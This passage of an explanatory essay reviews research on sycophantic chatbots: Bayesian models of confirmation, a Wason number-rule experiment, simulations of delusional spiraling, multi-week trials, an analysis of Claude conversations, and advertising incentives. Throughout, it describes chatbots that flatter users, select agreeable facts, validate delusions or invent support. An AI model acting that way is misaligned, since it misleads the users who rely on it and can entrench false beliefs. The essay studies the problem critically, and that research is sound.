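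If the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever the truth was, the two chances are equal and the ratio is 1. Its agreement gives her no evidence, so she should still be 60 percent sure after the third evening.

Real chatbots fall in between. If one agrees with 95 percent of correct opinions and 80 percent of incorrect ones, three agreeing answers should raise her belief only to about 72 percent. Even that is too high if the answers are not independent. A chatbot that learned something false about rent caps in training will probably repeat it every evening, so the second and third answers may give her no new evidence.

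### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

A chatbot that agrees with someone usually gives reasons too, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models how it selects them. A person sees a little evidence, forms a guess *h\**, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example *d* from the world, while a sycophantic one draws it from p(*d* | *h\**), the distribution of examples we would expect if the guess were true. The person updates the same way in both cases, multiplying the current probability of each hypothesis *h* by p(*d* | *h*) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one.

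The impartial chatbot moves the person's belief toward whichever hypothesis best predicts the world, while the sycophantic one moves it toward their original guess, because that guess determined the examples. This can happen without bias or wishful thinking if the person makes the single mistake of assuming that the examples came from the world.

Batista and Griffiths also proved that the sycophantic chatbot doesn't change the average belief across many users. Both results can hold because the changes in individual beliefs cancel out. For example, 100 people might each think that one explanation is 60 percent likely and its rival 40 percent likely. In the model, people state a guess in proportion to their belief, so about 60 of them name the first explanation and 40 name the second. The chatbot then gives each person examples that match their guess until they are nearly certain of it. The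 average belief in the first explanation is still about 60 percent, but people who were all unsure have split into two opposing groups.

### The number-rule experiment

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone might easily guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that followed the rule. The sequence 8, 10, 12 would fit the narrower guess, while 2, 8, 14 would show that it was wrong.

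The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. More of them left before giving a final confidence rating (16 percent, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), but even if everyone who left had failed, about 25 percent of the random-sequence group would have found the rule. Other differences in discovery were less clear. For example, the difference between people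 who saw sequences that fitted their guess and people who saw sequences that contradicted it was not statistically significant.

A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to give. Of this group, 11.8 percent found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot, although the difference could be due to chance. This result fits the evidence from political conversations and money decisions that one-sided selection of information matters more than flattery.

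No group in the experiment played without a chatbot. Wason's participants, who had no AI, mostly tested sequences that fitted their guesses, so people playing alone might have done as badly. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary chatbot did not correct a common mistake, but not that the chatbot made people reason worse.

Confidence also rose much less than in Ruth's case. She gained 26 points after two agreeing answers, while people with the ordinary chatbot gained 5.4 points after two new sequences. If they started at around 60 percent, they treated each sequence as favoring their belief by only about 1.1 to one. The game was abstract and took about five minutes, and Batista and Griffiths say it is unclear whether the same thing happens with political beliefs.

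### Growing certainty in an ideal reasoner

Some people have come to believe outlandish things after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using one for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases. These reports can't show how common the problem is, or whether the chatbots' agreement caused it.

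Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to find out whether agreement could cause it in principle. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief.
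2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever answer will most strengthen the opinion she stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as though the chatbot were always impartial.

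Each answer changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). If she starts at 50 percent, she becomes over 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous once the answers against them outnumber the answers for them by 12. The researchers called it a catastrophic spiral when a user reached 99 percent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of π.

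With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became sure of a falsehood. This was significantly more common even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic (π = 0.1). When every answer was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the falsehood and the other half of the truth, depending on which opinion they had stated first. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that replaced its sycophantic answers with random ones, which could be true or false. It misled fewer users because its random answers did not depend on what the user had just said.

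### Remedies that only partly work

In the model, stopping the chatbot from inventing things lowers the rate of catastrophic spirals, but the rate stays above that of an impartial chatbot because the chatbot can still choose which true facts to report. Although 40 percent of the facts point away from the truth, at least one of the two it draws will do so in 64 percent of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact can therefore give a user who doubts vaccines a true but misleading fact in most rounds.

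Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its answers how often it is. This user is much harder to mislead, but still reaches false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, false certainty becomes less common because constant agreement is easy to notice. Ruth's problem was easier when she knew her chatbot would always agree. If it agrees sometimes because the evidence supports her and sometimes regardless of the evidence, she has to guess how much to discount each answer.

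Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. Once users knew about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

However, the informed user's remaining risk is small. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, probability theory implies that she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of flattering him but kept spiraling.

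In other respects, the model makes false certainty easier to reach than it is in real life. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while a real person who doubts vaccines may also hear from a doctor, a skeptical brother and a newspaper. The simulated user also forgets nothing and treats every answer as a new, independent fact.

Nobody knows what value of π describes ordinary conversations. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50 to 70 percent from SycEval, a test of chatbots on mathematical and medical questions. Batista and Griffiths cite the same test and report that chatbots switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases, so the rate of harmful agreement may be much lower. The model shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty even in a rational user, but it cannot predict how many users will end up that way.

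### Trials that lasted for weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of repeated agreement. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be making a mistake.

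People's certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly different from that with the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how favorably people rated themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found higher self-ratings after a single political conversation.

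This is evidence against the idea that approval makes people steadily more confident in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular belief, because participants picked each session's topic from a list of 16, so their ratings would usually have concerned different matters. The chatbot also kept no record of earlier sessions. If a man complains to a chatbot about his sister every night, its agreement has many more chances to strengthen the same belief.

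Agreement did affect how people saw their relationships. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their willingness to seek advice from the chatbot was also closer to their willingness to seek it from friends and family, but this difference between the groups appeared early and persisted. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version.

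Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal conflicts in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues had found large effects in quarrels, but they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one. The result from Ibrahim and colleagues makes it more likely that the disapproving chatbot's criticism accounted for part of that difference. It isn't conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make amends rather than blame.

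Other long trials have tested something other than agreement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed UK policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal whatever the participant thought. *Talk2AI* (2026) reports conversations with 770 Italian adults over four waves and measures how far each session persuaded them.

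The British trial also varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people, and the friendlier versions were more sycophantic. On a 100-point scale, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet each week people felt sadder that the conversations had ended, especially with the friendly versions. Repetition can evidently weaken one response while strengthening another, so we can't assume that one conversation's effect on certainty will either grow or disappear over many conversations.

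No published study appears to have given people an agreeable chatbot for weeks and then measured whether their political views became more extreme or more certain. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, identifies much the same gap and suggests a six-month trial with 600 to 900 people in three groups. That may be too few, because even with 300 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, nearly twice the shift on X. Adjusting for people's initial views would let it detect smaller ones.

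### How fading and repetition combine

The political evidence therefore comes mainly from single conversations. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the chatbots' effect had faded when the researchers surveyed people again months later, though some of it was still detectable. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the only lasting change was a loss of confidence, so there was no gain in certainty to accumulate.

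The effects of conversations can add up even if each one fades, because the next conversation may come before the last one's effect has worn off. Suppose each conversation adds 4 points of certainty and 40 percent of that gain remains after a month, roughly the share that remained in one of the persuasion experiments. The total would level off at about 7 points with one conversation a month (4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + ...) and at about 21 with one a week. This assumes that the fiftieth conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely if people get used to praise. But a person who returns to the same subject every week could still be affected much more than one who raises it occasionally.

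The decision experiment offers a little evidence about repeated agreement, though each chat covered a new subject. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the order of the chats made no difference, so using the more sycophantic chatbot first did not noticeably change how people responded to the baseline one. Weekly AI users, who had presumably encountered the most chatbot agreement before, narrowed their choices more than other people did.

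### How often severe cases occur

Experiments on a few thousand people can easily miss a rare harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for rare harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. On a test set, over 95 percent of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

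The researchers' main category for false beliefs was "reality distortion potential". They called it severe when the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. This occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because someone may act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot.

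At the rate of 0.076 percent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

The researchers rated about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The 8 percent covers much more than delusions, because the researchers also counted conversations in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the chatbot. The conversations that distorted reality were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, as when a chatbot declares that someone's partner is a narcissist.

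The patterns in these conversations resemble those in the models. The chatbot most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by outright invention. Most of the conversations escalated as users built new claims on what the chatbot had confirmed, and users rarely checked their beliefs against other evidence. But the researchers looked for escalation only in conversations they had already classed as moderate or severe, so people who voiced a suspicion, heard agreement and then lost interest would mostly be missing. These conversations are consistent with agreement causing beliefs to grow, but they can't show that it did.

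Sharma and colleagues also could not link conversations by the same user, so they could show that severe cases were concentrated in certain subjects but not whether they were concentrated among certain people. If everyone has ten conversations a week and severe cases occur at random, about a third of users will have at least one in a year. If the same average rate comes from a few people who have them repeatedly, most users will never have one, but those few may be in serious trouble. The second possibility is closer to what Chandra and colleagues modeled and to the pattern on YouTube, where a small minority of viewers accounted for most extremist viewing.

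The conversations came from one company's chatbot, so rates may differ elsewhere. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because the models had changed, different people were submitting ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

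### What a stored memory could preserve

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts they kept seeing after they returned to the chronological feed. A chatbot's memory of its user could have a similar effect. Suppose the man tells a chatbot that his sister is selfish, and it saves a note that he has a selfish sister. Two months later he asks whether to invite her for a holiday, and the chatbot answers as if she is selfish. He may have forgotten that the idea came from him and may take the reply as independent support for it.

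Even if the company had since made the chatbot less sycophantic, the note would still be there. Removing the sycophancy would then not undo its effect, just as switching off X's algorithm did not move opinions back. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored context can also increase agreement in later replies.

Nobody has tested whether memory preserves beliefs in this way. Kirk and colleagues did randomize whether their chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on attachment or well-being. To test the effect on beliefs, researchers could switch long-term users of an agreeable chatbot to a neutral one and erase the stored memory for half of them. If users whose stored memory was kept stayed surer of their old grievances than the others, memory would be preserving beliefs as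 the followed accounts did on X.

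## Whether users prefer agreement and companies will supply it

People's own choices caused much of the one-sidedness in their news, and feeds ranked by engagement promoted whatever held attention, including hostile political posts. Chatbots could likewise become more agreeable over time if people choose the ones that take their side, or if companies train for agreement because it brings users back. In experiments, people clearly prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one, but they do not seem to prefer it to the ordinary chatbot they already have.

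### Agreeable chatbots compared with critical ones

Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people in their political experiments enjoyed validation from sycophantic chatbots and consistently chose them over disagreeable ones. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The main finding about preference compares sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones, not with the unmodified one.

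Cheng and colleagues found the same preference after live chats about real quarrels. On a seven-point scale, people who received approval from the chatbot rated its replies 0.46 points higher in quality than people who received disapproval, and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each.

The critical chatbot in that experiment had instructions to treat what the person had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Yet the increase in willingness to return was only about 13 percent, which implies that people who had talked to the critical chatbot still averaged about 4.7 out of 7 and were, on balance, willing to use it again.

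People may not know they are choosing agreement. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often whether it approved or disapproved. Pariser's worry about an invisible filter applies better to these chatbots than it did to the news most people got.

### Agreeable chatbots compared with neutral and ordinary ones

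Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, and the published test statistic implies that about 25 and 20 percent chose the other two. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

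The neutral chatbot had instructions to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so the result shows a preference for agreement over deliberate impartiality. Because ordinary chatbots agree more than the neutral one did, the result doesn't show whether people want more agreement than they usually get.

The same researchers found that people do not go to a chatbot looking for approval. They asked 228 people what support they would want with a personal problem from someone close to them or from an AI. People valued understanding and reassurance much more from the person (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), and valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and rated the support they received. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one on understanding and reassurance, but not on practical help. The preference for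 approval from a chatbot therefore seems to develop during use.

The most useful comparison includes an ordinary chatbot as well as more and less agreeable versions of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The researchers tested all four on standard sets of questions, then had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics with one of them.

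| Version | Accepted the user's framing of a problem | Still correct after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer | Satisfaction compared with the ordinary version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 20% | 82% | −0.64 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | about −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | about −0.12 |

The last two satisfaction figures are calculated from the differences that Naveed and Fain published. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one in satisfaction, respect or trust. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the ordinary one on all three ratings, including respect, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

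This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because they rated the chatbots after discussing matters of opinion, while the accuracy scores came from separate tests. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. People may also have disliked being made to doubt themselves, since their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one.

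In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants rated conversations with a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than conversations with the baseline version (p < 0.01 for both). After each decision, they also said whether they would use the same chatbot for a later one, knowing that their answer could count. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to reuse the more sycophantic version (p < 0.10).

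### A preferred level of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. This would explain most of the apparent conflict. If satisfaction rises with agreement up to some level and then levels off or falls, a sycophantic chatbot will satisfy users more than a critical or strictly neutral one, but no more than an ordinary one. The ratings that Naveed and Fain collected follow this pattern, though they can't show whether satisfaction falls beyond that level or stops rising.

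Such a result would not be surprising, because training on people's ratings would move a model toward the level of agreement they like and no further. A company would have little reason to make its chatbot more agreeable, which fits the lack of a clear trend across the 54 models that the economists tested. It would also have a reason not to make the chatbot much less agreeable. This reasoning predicts that sycophancy will persist at about its present level, which is less alarming than a spiral but still a problem for anyone who thinks that level is too high.

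How much sycophancy users prefer probably depends on the kind. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rate the chatbot. People who saw more excitement in the chatbot tended to view it favorably, and people who saw more obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, tended to view it unfavorably. The third part of sycophancy, uncritical agreement, had mixed associations with people's views of the chatbot. The readers were judging replies to another person, and flattery may be easier to notice when someone else receives it.

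If users object mainly to flattery, a company could remove the compliments and keep giving slanted answers. Ruth might be irritated if a chatbot called her question about the rent cap brilliant, but she would be less likely to notice that it had left out the best argument against the cap. The experiments on political opinions and decisions suggest that such omissions influence people more than praise does.

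The level of agreement users want may also vary with the subject. Someone who wants to earn money from a decision has a reason to be annoyed by a chatbot that only encourages him, while someone who has just quarreled with his sister may want that encouragement. Fortune (2026) similarly suggested that few people ask AI for false information, but that they might appreciate a chatbot that makes them feel better about a wrong choice. None of these experiments had people talk to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one about their own quarrels and then asked whether they would return.

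### When people choose to ask

People who do not look for a more agreeable chatbot might still consult the one they have mostly when it will confirm their views. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 percent of participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

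People asked for the chatbot more often in decisions where people tended to find the conversation useful and enjoyable, but not in those where it made people's choices diverge. This differs from selective exposure to news. However, the decisions were mostly about money, forecasts or policy, so they could not include cases like a man asking a chatbot about a dispute with his sister because his wife has already told him to apologize.

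### The argument that advertising will reward flattery

Brady and Finkel argue that the business model matters more than the technology. Social media companies made their money from advertising, so they ranked posts by engagement to keep people on their sites longer. Facebook introduced its first algorithm of this kind in 2009. Divisive posts captured attention, the ranking spread them, and users who received likes for outrage learned to post more of it. The companies did not intend to polarize anyone. Chatbots already flatter their users, and Brady and Finkel argue that once advertising makes long sessions profitable, companies will drift toward responses that bring users back, which rarely challenge them.

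OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February it was showing them to hundreds of millions of people on the free tier. Brady and Finkel wrote in June that ad revenue from more than 600 advertisers had passed an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks. Google had told advertisers it planned to bring ads to Gemini during 2026. Meta was using people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms.

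Brady and Finkel worry that a company that depends on engagement will design and train its model differently, even if no advertiser ever influences a reply. They think OpenAI's promise that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" doesn't address this concern.

Ad revenue was at first too small to explain much sycophancy. Even if only 200 million people saw the ads, $100 million a year is 50 cents per person. The incentive will grow if the revenue does. But models were already sycophantic without it. Cheng and colleagues finished testing 11 models in August 2025, months before ChatGPT carried ads, and seven of them were open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Training on users' approval can produce sycophancy without ads, though ads may add to it.

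Whether companies will supply agreement depends on whether it holds users' attention, and the evidence on this is thin. In the opinion discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, people exchanged an average of 3.6 messages and replies with the accuracy-first version and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, but the difference was not significant. The participants were paid and limited to seven exchanges, so the result is weak evidence of how long people would talk to a chatbot on their own time. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough than those who had talked to a neutral one. Agreement could therefore end some conversations sooner.

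Some evidence points in the other direction. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed a user's delusions. Agreement may have kept those users talking, or longer conversations may have made the chatbots more likely to agree. A company might also increase sycophancy just by adding a memory feature that people find convenient, since stored details about users made most models more agreeable in Jain's experiment.

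A chatbot company's incentives also depend on what advertisers pay for. If they mainly want to reach people who have just asked which running shoes to buy, the company profits from answering shopping questions well and earns little from an hour spent consoling someone about a breakup. If they pay for attention, as they do on social media feeds, Brady and Finkel's comparison fits much better.

### Paying customers and responsibility for errors

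The main reply to the advertising argument is that many customers pay for accuracy. A software firm will notice if its assistant approves code that crashes, and may switch to a competitor. A flat monthly subscription also brings in the same revenue however many messages the subscriber sends, while each reply costs money to produce. A company funded by subscriptions therefore has less reason to prolong conversations, although it still needs to keep subscribers satisfied enough to renew.

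But customers can reward accuracy only when they can recognize it. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the four chatbots. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever chatbot people had used, so on a simple task like this, a customer would see no benefit from a less sycophantic one. People find out that advice was bad when their code fails or their tax return comes back, but they seldom get such clear evidence about advice on a quarrel, and a man may never learn that his sister would have accepted an apology.

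The second part of the reply is that a chatbot company can't point to another author as responsible for a false answer, as a social media platform can when a user writes a false post. Rehani and colleagues warn that companies may face legal and financial consequences if users lose confidence that AI gives them honest answers, and Cheng and colleagues cite news coverage of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

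Lawsuits are most likely to follow severe and visible harm, so people are unlikely to sue over a chatbot that made them slightly overconfident. Fear of liability may even encourage sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* cites Turner and Eisikovits, who list avoiding liability, engagement and data collection among the commercial pressures that favor sycophancy. Presumably a reply that contradicts nobody is less likely to draw a complaint.

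The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 supports both sides. Users' votes had probably helped cause its flattery, as Brady and Finkel would expect, but the quick withdrawal suggests that obvious flattery can hurt a company's reputation. That risk may be a weaker check on a slant that users do not notice.

### What developers can change and measure

Companies can reduce sycophancy. Using only written instructions, Naveed and Fain cut the rate at which their model accepted a user's framing from 50 to 20 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed (from 54.3 to 53.0 percent). Other researchers have reduced sycophancy through further training or by adjusting a model's internal workings. The obstacle is more commercial than technical, because people liked the more accurate version least.

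Changing a chatbot's tone is easier but probably has less effect, since tone made no difference to people's judgments in the quarrel experiments. Fortune quoted Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, as saying "it’s really about what the AI tells you about your actions."

Testing for sycophancy before each release would help, but whether a new model appears less sycophantic depends on which behavior the company measures. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini both validated users in 94 percent of replies. But when the researchers described the same conflict from each person's side, the strong version cleared both people in 63 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the mild version and 25 percent for the ordinary one.

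On another test, the ordinary version looked as sycophantic as any. Each version judged poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a statement that the user really liked them. When the two responses differed in tone, the one that followed the statement was more positive 95 percent of the time for the ordinary version, 90 percent for the strongly sycophantic version and 65 percent for the accuracy-first one. A developer could improve a model's results on the quarrel test without reducing this tendency.

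Rehani and colleagues reduced their scale to eight questions and found that AI models could use it to tell highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. A company could therefore apply it cheaply to every release. Cheng and colleagues do not expect market forces alone to solve the problem, and propose that regulators could require companies to audit a model's behavior before releasing it.

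### Evidence that would favor each side

Researchers could compare a chatbot's free version, which carries ads, with its paid version. Each month, they would send both versions the same questions, once with an opinion in favor and once with an opinion against, and measure how far the answers shifted toward the user's opinion. If the shift grew in the free version and stayed level in the paid one, that would support Brady and Finkel's argument. If it stayed level or shrank in both, that would strengthen the reply. If it grew in both, that would suggest a shared cause, such as training on users' approval.

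The comparison would work only if both versions used the same underlying model, because free users may get a smaller one. It could also miss the effect entirely if a company trained one model for everybody and made it more agreeable to increase ad revenue, because subscribers would get the same model. To detect that, researchers would need to compare companies that depend on ads with companies that do not, and follow both groups from before the ads began.

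Evidence about demand for agreement would have to come from what people do over months. A company could give a random group of users a less agreeable chatbot and count how many returned or renewed their subscriptions. If they left, candor would reduce the company's revenue, and competition would discourage it. If they gave lower ratings but stayed, the company could ignore some of the ratings without losing customers.

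Preferences might also change if people could see how freely a sycophantic chatbot gives its approval. Cheng and colleagues compare such a chatbot to a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere, and suggest that people might then value its approval less. To test this, an experimenter could show users who had asked about a quarrel how the chatbot replied to the other person in it, and then ask which chatbot they wanted to use next.
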